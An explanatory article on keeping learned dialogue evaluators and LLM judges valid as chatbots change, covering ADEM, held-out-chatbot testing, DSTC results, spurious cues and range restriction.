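# Keeping a learned dialogue evaluator valid as chatbots change

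## What a learned dialogue evaluator is and what can change around it

A learned dialogue evaluator is a model that scores chatbot responses in place of human raters. Its builders train, tune or calibrate it on responses that people have already rated, until its scores come close to the human ratings. It can then score thousands of new responses in less than an hour, so developers can compare versions of a chatbot without hiring raters for each one. Researchers have built these evaluators from small neural networks since about 2017, and more recently from large language models.

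The ratings come from one period, though, and chatbots keep changing. An evaluator that agreed well with people on one year's chatbots may rank the next year's wrongly, and its scores may look no different when it does. Anyone responsible for such an evaluator needs to know what its scores meant at the start and what can change afterwards.

### Why chatbot responses are hard to score

*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) separates task-oriented systems, such as one that finds a restaurant, from conversational agents, which have no set task. A program can check a restaurant finder's work by counting how often the user got a suitable restaurant. A conversational agent's work has no such event to count, so evaluating it means judging whether each response was a good thing to say at that point. People can judge this, but they are slow and expensive,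 and they do not always agree with one another or with themselves.

The less expensive alternative, word-overlap metrics, came from machine translation. BLEU, the best known of them, counts the short word sequences that a system's output shares with a human-written reference text, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. This works well for translation because two good translations of the same sentence tend to use many of the same words, whereas two good replies to the same remark may have nothing in common.

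*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of word overlap misjudging a reply. One speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. "Nah, let's do something active" is a good answer, but the reference reply is an eager remark about a film on Turing. The two share no words, so BLEU gives the good answer the lowest possible score. Overlap also ignores the conversation. If the preceding line had asked about good movies, "something active" would no longer make sense, but its overlap score would not change.

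This difficulty is usually called the one-to-many problem, because one context has many valid responses. Adding references helps a little, but Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that nobody can collect enough of them to cover the possible replies. The problem makes word-overlap metrics unreliable. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) had already found in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* that these metrics correlated very weakly with human ratings on Twitter conversations, and not at all on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

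### ADEM, the model case

Lowe and colleagues proposed learning the scoring rule from ratings instead. Their evaluator, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), is simple enough to write down in full.

The data were 4,104 responses to 1,026 Twitter conversations, four to each. Three of the four came from chatbots. Two were retrieval systems, which pick an existing human-written reply, one by matching weighted words (TF-IDF) and the other with a neural network (the Dual Encoder). The third, HRED, is a neural network that composes its own reply. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fourth response, and other workers rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5. The team collected only one rating per response so that the budget would cover more responses. They trained on 2,872 of the examples and kept 616 for validation and 616 for the final test.

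ADEM turns three texts into vectors (lists of numbers): the conversation so far, the reference reply and the response under evaluation. The network that does this had earlier learned to predict the next line of a dialogue, and the human ratings do not alter it. The score is then

$$s = \frac{u^{T} M w + v^{T} N w - \alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $u$ the vector for the conversation, $v$ the vector for the reference reply and $w$ the vector for the chatbot's response. Training on the ratings adjusts only the matrices $M$ and $N$. The term $u^{T} M w$ grows when the transformed response $Mw$ is close to the conversation vector $u$, and $v^{T} N w$ grows when $Nw$ is close to the reference vector $v$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5.

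Training looks for the $M$ and $N$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i} (s_i - h_i)^2 + \gamma \lVert \theta \rVert_2$$

The first part sums the squared difference between ADEM's score $s_i$ and the human rating $h_i$ over the training examples. The second part penalizes large entries in the matrices, where $\theta$ is the set of all entries and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the best version used vectors of 50 numbers, so the two matrices have 5,000 adjustable entries in total, more than the number of ratings used to fit them.

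On the test responses, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings. (Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line.) The correlation for BLEU-2, which is based on single words and word pairs, was 0.120. Both halves of ADEM's formula contributed, since a version with only the conversation term reached 0.363 and one with only the reference term reached 0.360. When Lowe and colleagues compared the average scores for each of the four sources, ADEM's correlation rose to 0.954.

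Both figures are weaker than they look beside BLEU's. With a correlation of 0.436, ADEM's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, though some of the rest is surely noise because each response had only one rater. The 0.954 is calculated from only four points, one of which represents people, so it barely passes the 0.95 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

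Squared error also penalizes large mistakes so heavily that the safest predictions are close to the average rating. In one published example, a speaker who has just beaten a video game is offered a cookie and told to come and get it. Raters gave the reply "no way man" a 5 and three irrelevant replies a 1 each. ADEM gave "no way man" 3.4 and the irrelevant replies about 2.9. It ranked them correctly but shrank a four-point gap to half a point. Correlation does not detect this kind of shrinkage, but a filter that blocked every response ADEM scored below 2 would have let all four through.

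Ryan Lowe later published an account of the work on ADEM on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers criticise their own papers. The crowd workers had little reason to write long replies, so they wrote short ones, and early versions of ADEM did well by scoring short responses highly. The team tried to correct for this by oversampling, but Lowe doubts that it fully worked. An evaluator that relies on a cue like length can do well on data where the cue happens to hold. ADEM's agreement with people dropped steeply on chatbots left out of its training, and other researchers later showed that small changes to the input could easily throw off its scores. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Lowe recalls telling colleagues at the time, "I wouldn't actually use it to evaluate dialogue systems yet."

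### From small networks to LLM judges

Later evaluators dropped the reference reply, since it was the source of the one-to-many problem, and relied more on language models pretrained on large amounts of text. Mehri and colleagues list some two dozen from the years up to 2021, many of which combine separate models for fluency, relevance and other qualities. Large language models then made it possible to skip most of the training. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, describe the main designs of 2023. GPTScore measures a response's quality by the probability a language model assigns to it. G-Eval gives the model a description of the criteria, has it write out its own evaluation steps, and averages the score over repeated runs. LLM-Eval uses a single prompt to get several quality scores. Fine-tuning, or further training an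 existing model on rated examples, remained useful. *Soda-Eval* (2024) reports that it improved openly available models as dialogue evaluators. An evaluator built on a large language model, whether by fine-tuning or by prompting alone, is called an LLM judge. In a prompted judge, the wording of the prompt plays the same role as $M$ and $N$ in ADEM and has the same weakness, because people choose that wording by checking it against ratings from a particular time.

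### Agreement over responses and agreement over chatbots

ADEM's two headline numbers both measure how well its scores agree with human scores. Response-level correlation measures agreement on single responses, while system-level correlation measures agreement on the average scores of whole chatbots. The invented scores below show how much the two correlations can differ.

| Chatbot | Human scores for three responses | Evaluator scores for the same responses | Human average | Evaluator average |
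|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2.2, 1.6, 2.2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3.2, 2.6, 3.2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 4.2, 3.6, 4.2 | 4 | 4 |

The averages match, so the system-level correlation is 1. Pooled over all nine responses, the response-level correlation is 0.67, which most people in the field would consider good. Within any one chatbot it is 0. For example, the evaluator's scores do not separate C's best response from its worst. The 0.67 comes entirely from differences between the chatbots.

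The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose an evaluator copied the human scores exactly but added two points to every response from chatbot A. Its correlation with the human scores within each chatbot would be 1, but it would rate chatbot A, the worst, as highly as the best. A published response-level correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was calculated across all the chatbots together or for each one separately.

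### Validity

Which of these numbers matters depends on how the scores will be used. Validity is the degree to which an evaluator's scores support the conclusion drawn from them, such as that one chatbot is better than another. The evaluator in the table is valid for ranking A, B and C, but useless for picking out C's bad responses. So it makes little sense to call an evaluator valid without naming the use. Validity is understood in a similar way in social science measurement theory. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies that theory to LLM judges and treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context.

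A correlation with human ratings is evidence that an evaluator is valid for the chatbots and raters included in the comparison. Extending that conclusion to other chatbots needs separate support. Scoring two chatbots with the same evaluator and procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison, as the two-point bonus for chatbot A shows. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which deals with attacks on AI systems, makes the general argument that using the same procedure on both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

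### What can change

Let $x$ be a conversation together with the response under evaluation, $y$ the rating a person gives the response, and $f(x)$ the evaluator's score. Agreement between $f(x)$ and $y$ depends on which $x$ occur, on how people rate a given $x$, and on $f$. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

**The distribution of $x$.** New chatbots write differently and new users bring new subjects, so the data the evaluator scores differ from the data it was trained on. This change is called distribution shift. Mendonça and colleagues had three members of their lab check 100 dialogues from a collection generated by GPT-3.5, and the annotators found no fluency errors. An evaluator whose correlation with human ratings came from detecting broken sentences would find none in these dialogues. Similarly, if every new chatbot resembled C in the table, the response-level correlation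 would fall from 0.67 to 0, even with the same evaluator and raters.

**The evaluator $f$.** ADEM's matrices stay the same until someone replaces them, but *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that the provider of an LLM judge hosted on company servers may update the model or its instructions without notice. A new version can score an unchanged text differently, and the difference can be large. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored the same machine-learning research proposals with successive versions of three open models. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5, and Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. The sizes of these effects may well differ for dialogue, since research proposals are not chat and the Mistral model still distinguished good from bad on code reviews in the same experiments.

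**The human standard.** What raters count as a good response under their guidelines also changes. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's output. The participants needed criteria to grade, but worked out those criteria by grading, and some went back to change earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Nine people doing one task is thin evidence, and the study covers a single sitting rather than years. Over the longer run, Mehri and colleagues expect dialogue raters to shift their focus from fluency and relevance to long-term coherence and common sense as chatbots improve. A company can also change the standard overnight by rewriting its policy.

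The literature uses "judge drift" in two senses. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the cases, the users or the policies have changed. *Who Drifted* uses it for a change in the judge itself. The remedies differ, so it is safer to say which of $x$, $f$ and the human standard has changed. Often more than one has. For example, ADEM showed no correlation with ratings on an earlier Twitter collection, where the responses were different and the raters were computer science students instead of crowd workers. The ADEM team attributed the result to how the data had been collected.

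An invented conversation shows how a frozen evaluator goes wrong. A user mentions that she does not eat meat, and a few lines later asks what to cook tonight. The evaluator was trained on older chatbots whose bad replies were mostly off topic, so it learned to reward replies that stay on topic. One old chatbot replies "i like music, do you have pets", which gets 1.3 from the evaluator and 1 from people. Another replies "Maybe a mushroom risotto?", which gets 4.4 from the evaluator and 5 from people. For both of these replies, the evaluator's scores are close to people's.

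Now two new chatbots answer the same question. One suggests the risotto again, and again gets 4.4 from the evaluator and 5 from people. The other offers a fluent, friendly recipe for chicken in white wine. People give it 2 because the user does not eat meat, but the evaluator gives it 4.7 because the reply is entirely about dinner. The evaluator therefore ranks the worse chatbot first. Neither its weights nor the human standard has changed. Raters would always have marked down chicken for a vegetarian, but the older chatbots seldom managed to suggest it. The evaluator would still give the old replies 1.3 and 4.4.

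A change in the human standard could also make the evaluator's scores wrong, even with no new chatbot. Suppose raters gave the reply "Mushroom risotto! I made it last night and it was delicious" a 5 because they liked its warmth. A later guideline tells them to mark down any chatbot that claims to have cooked dinner, and the same reply now gets a 2. The evaluator's score still matches the original 5, which is now out of date.

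## Testing the evaluator on chatbots it has not seen

An evaluator that gives a chicken recipe 4.7 when the user is a vegetarian can still pass an ordinary test, because the test contains no such reply. The builders usually set aside a random share of the rated responses, train the evaluator on the rest, and measure its agreement with the ratings on that share. Every chatbot in the test then also appears in the training data. The result is a fair estimate of how the evaluator will do on more responses from the same chatbots, but it may be far too high for a chatbot with no responses in the training data. To estimate how it will do on a new chatbot, the builders have to leave all responses from some chatbots out of training and test on those.

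### How to hold out a chatbot

The procedure needs ratings for several chatbots, preferably from the same raters working under the same guidelines.

1. Pick one chatbot and remove all of its responses from the data used for training and tuning. For an LLM judge, tuning includes the choice of prompt, so a chatbot whose ratings guided that choice is no longer unseen.
2. Keep the test conversations out of training as well, so that neither the chatbot nor the conversation is familiar.
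3. Train the evaluator, score the held-out chatbot's responses, and calculate the correlation with human scores over those responses alone.
4. Compare the evaluator's average score for that chatbot with the human average. Step 3 cannot detect a constant error, such as the two-point bonus for chatbot A in the earlier example.
5. Train a second evaluator on the same number of examples, this time with the chatbot included, and test it on the same responses. The gap between the two evaluators is the cost of not having seen the chatbot.
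6. Repeat with the other chatbots.

Where release dates are known, it is better to train on the older chatbots and test on the newer ones. Leaving out each chatbot in turn often keeps a close relative or a more advanced chatbot in the training data, which an evaluator in real use won't have when it scores next year's chatbots. A split by date also helps with a problem specific to LLM judges, which is that the underlying language model may have been pretrained on a chatbot's output. Nobody outside the company that built the model can check this, but the pretraining data cannot include output from a chatbot released after pretraining.

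The number of responses, $n$, also matters because the 95 per cent margin of error for a weak correlation is about $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$. This is 0.16 for 150 responses and 0.06 for 1,000.

### ADEM's leave-one-out test

Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM four more times, each time leaving out one of its four sources of responses. They then measured the Spearman correlation between ADEM's scores and human scores. This correlation compares how the two rank the responses and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

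| Source left out of training | Correlation on the full test set | Correlation on the left-out source |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF retrieval | 0.406 | 0.186 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.364 | 0.026 |
| HRED | 0.393 | 0.151 |
| Human replies | 0.292 | 0.216 |
| Average | 0.364 | 0.145 |

Lowe and colleagues' conclusion that ADEM generalizes to every source except the Dual Encoder is generous. The highest correlation on a left-out source, 0.216, accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in the human ranking, and the result for HRED is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The test also does not establish that ADEM did worse on the Dual Encoder than on the other sources, because each source had only about 154 test responses and the margins of error overlap.

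The numbers in the bottom row's apparent fall, from 0.364 to 0.145, are not directly comparable because the full test set pools all four sources. Raters gave the two retrieval systems low scores, HRED higher ones, and human replies the highest, so an evaluator gains correlation just by telling the sources apart, as it did with chatbots A, B and C. It loses this advantage on a single source, whether or not that source was in the training data.

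The control in step 5 is missing. Lowe and colleagues did train a version of ADEM on all four sources with a random quarter of the data removed, which makes the amount of training data equal. It scored 0.378 on the full test set, but they give no figures for it on single sources. If it had scored 0.15 on the Dual Encoder's responses, then leaving the Dual Encoder out of training would have lowered the score by about 0.12. If it had scored only 0.03, leaving the Dual Encoder out would have made no difference, and ADEM would have been bad at judging that system either way.

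The figures for the full test set cannot show whether the evaluator works on chatbots it has not seen. The average of 0.364 is close to the control's 0.378, but three quarters of the test responses came from sources still in the training data, so a serious failure on the remaining quarter would hardly show in the average.

### Five systems in sequence

Li, He and colleagues (2019) made the missing comparison in *How to Evaluate the Next System*. They collected replies to posts from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, using a retrieval system, three neural networks that compose their own replies, and crowd workers. Five annotators rated each reply as bad, fair or good, and a vote decided the label. Of the 30,000 rated replies, 5,000 were for testing. All the replies to a post went into the same part of the data, so the test posts were new to the evaluator.

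The evaluator was a version of ADEM. Li and colleagues trained it once, on the retrieval system's replies, and then applied it to the other four sources in an order meant to imitate the progress of chatbot technology. For comparison, they trained a separate evaluator on each source. The table gives the Spearman correlation within each source.

| Source of the replies | Evaluator trained once, on the retrieval system | Evaluator trained on this source |
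|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Network with attention | 0.247 | 0.488 |
| Network with keywords | 0.236 | 0.459 |
| Variational network (CVAE) | 0.176 | 0.337 |
| Human replies | 0.129 | 0.164 |

The correlations in the left-hand column fall steadily from 0.370 to 0.129. The right-hand column shows that part of this decline arose because the CVAE's replies were harder to score than those of the network with attention, even for an evaluator trained on them. For the three neural networks, the evaluator trained once reached 51, 51 and 52 per cent of the correlation reached by an evaluator trained on each network's own replies. Not having seen the system roughly halved the agreement each time, and the proportion lost did not grow as the systems became more advanced.

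The last row is less certain. Taken at face value, it means that human replies were hard for both evaluators to score and that not having trained on them made almost no difference, since a gap of 0.035 could be chance. But Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment in a random order that began with the human replies. At the first step, the evaluator trained once and the evaluator trained per source have both learned only from those replies, so they should have the same score, but the table gives 0.370 for one and 0.164 for the other.

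The odd figure is probably 0.164. Four other training methods in the same table had also seen only human replies at that step, and they scored between 0.368 and 0.379. An evaluator updated from one source to the next reached 0.380 on the human replies, so 0.164 is not the limit. If the right figure is about 0.37, the evaluator trained once lost about 0.24 on the human replies, and none of that loss came from the replies being harder to score. The results for the three neural networks are the same either way.

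Li and colleagues trained ADEM on more systems, but this did not close the gap between systems inside and outside the training data. They had only five systems, so this is weak evidence about an evaluator trained on dozens.

### Weak and strong generators

The most carefully controlled test of this kind for LLM judges comes from mathematics. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 olympiad-style problems with known answers. They had nine language models, called generators, answer each problem 20 times. The weak generators, such as Gemma 2 9B, answered correctly 17 to 26 per cent of the time, and the strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B, 42 to 50 per cent. The strong generators were also generally newer, so the two groups stand in for chatbots from two periods.

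The judge receives a problem with two answers, one right and one wrong, and has to pick the right one. Both answers come from the same generator, so the judge cannot succeed by recognizing which generator is better. It receives each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The weak and strong test sets use the same problems, none of which appeared in training.

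Singh and colleagues trained three base models in three ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on correct judgements written by GPT-4o, another was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect judgements, and the third combined the two. Their measure of how well a judge copes with newer generators is

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

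where $J_{\text{weak}}$ is a judge trained on weak generators' answers, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}$ are its accuracy on strong and weak generators' answers. A negative value means that the judge does worse on the newer answers. The values below, in percentage points, come from the accuracies in the paper's appendix. The column for untrained models applies the same subtraction to the base models before any training as judges.

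| Base model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.03 | −4.15 | −5.47 | −3.18 |
| Ministral 8B | −4.67 | −4.02 | −1.55 | −3.46 |
| Mistral 24B | −2.72 | −0.92 | −3.20 | −6.20 |

All nine trained judges did worse on the strong generators' answers, by between 0.92 and 6.20 points. The Mistral judge trained both ways fell the most, from 71.41 to 65.21 per cent. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, a difference below about 2.8 points could be chance, so neither of the two smallest drops is strong evidence on its own. Neither the base model nor the training method predicts the size of the drop.

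The models in the untrained column lost 3.5 points on average, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6, even though they had no weak answers to get used to. So FutureProof mixes unfamiliar answers with harder ones, the same flaw as in the left-hand column of the Baidu experiment. The untrained models are an imperfect control, though, because Llama fell from 30.79 per cent to 27.76, which is so close to guessing that it could hardly have fallen further.

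Judges trained on the strong generators' answers provide better evidence. Eight of those nine did better on strong answers than on weak ones, which would be surprising if strong answers were just harder to judge. They also beat the judges trained on weak answers in every comparison on strong answers. Familiarity with the generators therefore matters, though the raw FutureProof values do not measure how much.

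The size of the effect depends on the subject. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from law, psychology and other fields. All six values were again negative, but they ranged only from −0.10 to −1.79, and none by itself was large enough to rule out chance.

**New questions.** In the same experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the generators the same and changed the questions. They tested each judge on new answers to problems from its training set and on answers to problems outside that set. On the mathematics data, judges trained on weak answers lost 2.08 to 8.01 points on the new problems. Judges trained on strong answers lost up to 10.17 points, though one of the nine gained slightly. The untrained base models changed by less than 2 points, so the new problems were not much harder.

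New questions therefore lowered these judges' scores at least as much as new generators did, and a test that reuses training questions can be badly misleading. The Mistral judge trained both ways scored 76.90 per cent on weak generators' new answers to its training problems, but 65.21 per cent on strong generators' answers to new problems. This is why step 2 of the procedure keeps the conversations separate. Lowe and colleagues also kept them separate for ADEM, so their low figures already include the effect of unfamiliar conversations.

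A mathematics answer key applies the same standard to old and new answers, so the drop in accuracy cannot come from noisy raters or a change in the human standard. Mathematics is therefore a good setting for showing that a change in the responses alone can make a judge less accurate.

The experiment cannot show how large the drop would be for conversation, where many replies are acceptable and a bad one may be tactless rather than false. It also leaves out very easy and very hard problems, because a pair exists only if a generator got the problem both right and wrong within its 20 attempts. Both answers in a pair come from the same generator, so the experiment does not test whether a judge would rank one generator above another, which is the main use of a dialogue evaluator.

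### Testing on other people's datasets

Researchers who cannot retrain an evaluator can still test it on rated responses that others collected. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) tested 23 metrics on 10 datasets this way in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, all of which predate LLM judges. The table gives response-level Spearman correlations for four of the metrics.

| Dataset | ADEM | USR | GRADE | METEOR |
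|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR TopicalChat | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| USR PersonaChat | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GRADE ConvAI2 | −0.06 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| GRADE DailyDialog | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GRADE EmpatheticDialogues | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Yeh and colleagues found that most of the metrics did best on the datasets on which their developers had first evaluated them. ADEM learned from Twitter conversations, and its scores agree slightly with people's on the Twitter data and essentially not at all elsewhere. The USR and GRADE datasets are named after the neural metrics that their developers used them to present. GRADE does well on its own ConvAI2 data and poorly on Twitter. Yeh and colleagues suggest that developers choose a metric's design and settings with a particular dataset in mind, even when the metric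 never trains on that dataset's ratings, as with USR and GRADE, which learned from dialogue text and not from human scores.

The last column shows that unfamiliar data can't explain every low correlation. METEOR measures word overlap and isn't trained on dialogue, yet its correlation ranges from 0.39 to 0.01. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the chatbots. The simpler ones in the USR and Twitter data made obvious mistakes, which word overlap can detect, while those in the GRADE data were better. Topics, raters and guidelines also differ between these datasets, so a low correlation on a new dataset is a good reason to distrust an evaluator there but only weak evidence about why it failed.

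An evaluator can do even worse at ranking whole chatbots. On conversations with 20 chatbots from a 2021 competition, which were more advanced, GRADE's system-level Pearson correlation with human ratings was −0.674, so it tended to score the better chatbots lower. This was a hard test, because GRADE is designed to score single replies and not long conversations. Two of the datasets in the table, GRADE DailyDialog and GRADE EmpatheticDialogues, contain responses from only two chatbots. The system-level correlation on these datasets is nearly worthless as evidence, because with two chatbots it can only be 1 or −1, depending on whether GRADE ranks them in the same order as people do.

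### Splits by date in the dialogue challenges

The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions, used the more realistic design. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleventh challenge, in which participants received rated conversations from the previous challenge for development. The hidden test set included newer chatbots, among them ChatGPT and BlenderBot 3.

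The twelfth challenge split the chatbots by date. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 185 development conversations from early 2023 and early 2024, and 120 test conversations from late 2024. The test chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Llama 3 and a model from Cohere. Participants had to use models with fewer than 13 billion parameters to predict human scores for whole conversations on ten qualities, such as empathy and relevance.

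*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Conversations* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) reports results on both sides of the split. The team trained a regression model for each quality on half of the development conversations and two older datasets, and used the other half of the conversations for validation. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.42 on the validation half to 0.15 on the test set. Prompted LLM judges started lower and fell less, from 0.22 to 0.15. A hybrid that used whichever approach had done better in validation for each quality had the highest validation score, 0.50, but scored 0.14 on the test set, no better than the other two.

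Even 0.15 is an overestimate, because the challenge ignored the sign of each correlation. A judge that ranked conversations backwards on some quality got the same credit as one that ranked them correctly. For example, the prompted judge's −0.22 for skill counted as 0.22 and raised its average.

Newer chatbots are only one possible reason for the fall. Elizabeth and colleagues found that the human scores used different ranges in the development and test data. Relevance, for example, ran from 0 to 100 in the development data and from 1 to 10 in the test data. A different range does not by itself lower a Spearman correlation, because rescaling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

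Mixed ranges within the development data, on the other hand, could have inflated the validation results. For relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity, most of the human scores lay between 6 and 10 on a supposedly 100-point scale, as if raters had scored some conversations out of 10 and others out of 100. If so, a model could have achieved a high correlation by recognizing which group a conversation came from, just as an evaluator gains pooled correlation by telling chatbots apart.

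The regression results fit this explanation, although Elizabeth and colleagues did not test it. Those four qualities had validation correlations between 0.68 and 0.79, while none of the other six exceeded 0.41. On the test set, the four correlations fell to between −0.10 and 0.14. Some of the agreement that the evaluator appears to lose may therefore never have existed. Before comparing results from two periods, it is worth checking that raters used the same scale in both and calculating the correlation separately for each batch of ratings.

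Mendonça and colleagues think the large drop in correlation between the development and test sets probably has a different cause. Every automatic metric in the challenge favoured Mistral relative to the other chatbots, whereas people ranked it significantly lower. Comparing average scores, as in step 4, would reveal such an error, but the correlation within Mistral's conversations would not. The test set is also too small for the within-chatbot analysis. It has an average of 20 conversations per chatbot, so each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.5.

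## Why evaluators fail on newer chatbots

Testing an evaluator on chatbots it wasn't trained on shows how much agreement it loses, but not why. The metrics in the twelfth DSTC that favoured Mistral may have rewarded something superficial in its replies or missed its mistakes, and the correlations alone don't show which. The right repair depends on the cause. Training on newer replies may correct a preference for long ones, but it won't give a small model the facts it needs to spot a false answer. Five causes recur in the literature, and an evaluator often fails for more than one of them.

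### Cues that stop going with quality

An evaluator trained on ratings learns whatever predicts them, which may not be what the raters cared about. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, imagine a test set in which every reply is either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would do very well on it but be useless on replies that were all grammatical. They call a feature like grammar a spurious correlate when human scores correlate with it in the evaluator's usual test data but not in more carefully constructed data, while the evaluator's scores correlate with it in both datasets.

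Length is the oldest example. To stop ADEM from using it, Lowe and colleagues sorted the training examples into bins by word count and human score, then drew extra examples from some bins so that length would no longer predict score. In the test set, length alone had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ratings, higher than BLEU-2 or any other word-overlap metric they tried. This positive correlation means that longer responses got higher ratings, but the paper describes a preference for shorter ones, so one of the two is presumably a mistake. Resampling works whether raters prefer longer or shorter responses, but only for cues that the builders have thought of.

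Lowe and colleagues also expected generic wording to cause problems. People often give a bland reply a high score because it suits many conversations, and an evaluator trained on those scores will also score bland replies highly. "I'm not sure" is a fairly good answer when most of the competing replies are off topic, but it becomes one of the worst once nearly every reply is on topic. In *Soda-Eval*, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, one of the two most common faults was a lack of engagement, mostly in replies such as "ok" and "sure".

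Durmus and colleagues checked several neural dialogue metrics for this kind of reliance. The table gives response-level Spearman correlations for the most consistent of them, USL-H, which combines separate models of whether a reply is understandable, sensible and likely.

| Dataset | USL-H and human scores | USL-H and response length |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| TopicalChat | 0.318 | 0.359 |
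| DailyDialog | 0.094 | −0.208 |

USL-H's scores correlate with length at least as strongly as with human scores, and on DailyDialog the correlation with length reverses direction. The metric therefore responds to features that accompany long replies in some datasets and short replies in others, rather than giving a fixed bonus for length. These correlations don't prove that it relies on length, because where longer replies are better, a perfect evaluator's scores would also rise with length. But on TopicalChat, a combination of length and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the words) agreed with human scores better than any learned metric, even though neither measure uses the conversation.

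Better evidence comes from testing metrics on replies where a cue and the quality it usually accompanies don't occur together. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2022) had people label about 12,000 chatbot replies according to whether a given source text supported them. Replies that copy wording from the source usually are supported by it, so copying can serve as a cue for support. But when the team grouped the replies by how much they copied, every similarity metric they tested gave higher scores, on average, to unsupported replies with a lot of copied wording than to supported replies that paraphrased the source. A new chatbot that put the same facts into its own words would therefore score lower without being any less accurate.

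LLM judges have the same problem. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) studied 21 of them on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. The more verbose answer tends to be preferred in one of these datasets, Nectar, and rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge tuned on Nectar would carry over a preference for verbosity that tends to be wrong on PPE Best-of-K. Cues like this fail much faster when a chatbot is trained against the evaluator, but ordinary progress in chatbots is enough to make them unreliable.

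### Chatbots that differ less in quality

Even an evaluator that doesn't rely on such cues will agree less with people when chatbots become more alike in quality. Telling a good reply from a terrible one is easy, and older chatbots produced plenty of terrible ones. If nearly all newer replies deserve a 4 or a 5, the differences the evaluator has to detect shrink, while its errors may stay the same size. Statisticians call this range restriction.

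To calculate its size, suppose that the evaluator's score is $f = a + by + e$. Here $y$ is the human rating, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $e$ is an error that is unrelated to $y$ and has standard deviation $s$. If the human ratings have standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared correlation between $f$ and $y$ is

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{b^2\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

Now let the standard deviation of the ratings change to $u\sigma$, so that $u$ is the ratio of the new spread to the old. Replacing $\sigma$ with $u\sigma$, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the old total variance $b^2\sigma^2 + s^2$, gives the new correlation:

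$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

If an evaluator has a correlation of 0.6 and the standard deviation of the ratings falls from 1.25 points to 0.5, then $u = 0.4$. The correlation drops to $0.24/\sqrt{0.64 + 0.0576}$, or about 0.29, even though the evaluator's errors are the same size as before.

The formula applies to Pearson correlation. It assumes that the same straight line relates the evaluator's scores to the ratings in both periods, and that the errors are equally large for good and bad responses. Both assumptions are less likely to hold when many ratings are at the top of the scale.

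Noise in the ratings is a more serious problem because it doesn't shrink when chatbots improve. Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1, rater noise has a standard deviation of 0.75, and the evaluator's correlation with single ratings is 0.6. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.2, the standard deviation of the ratings falls only from 1.25 to 0.78. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.42, but the actual correlation would be about 0.06. It is therefore better to average several raters' scores before calculating $u$.

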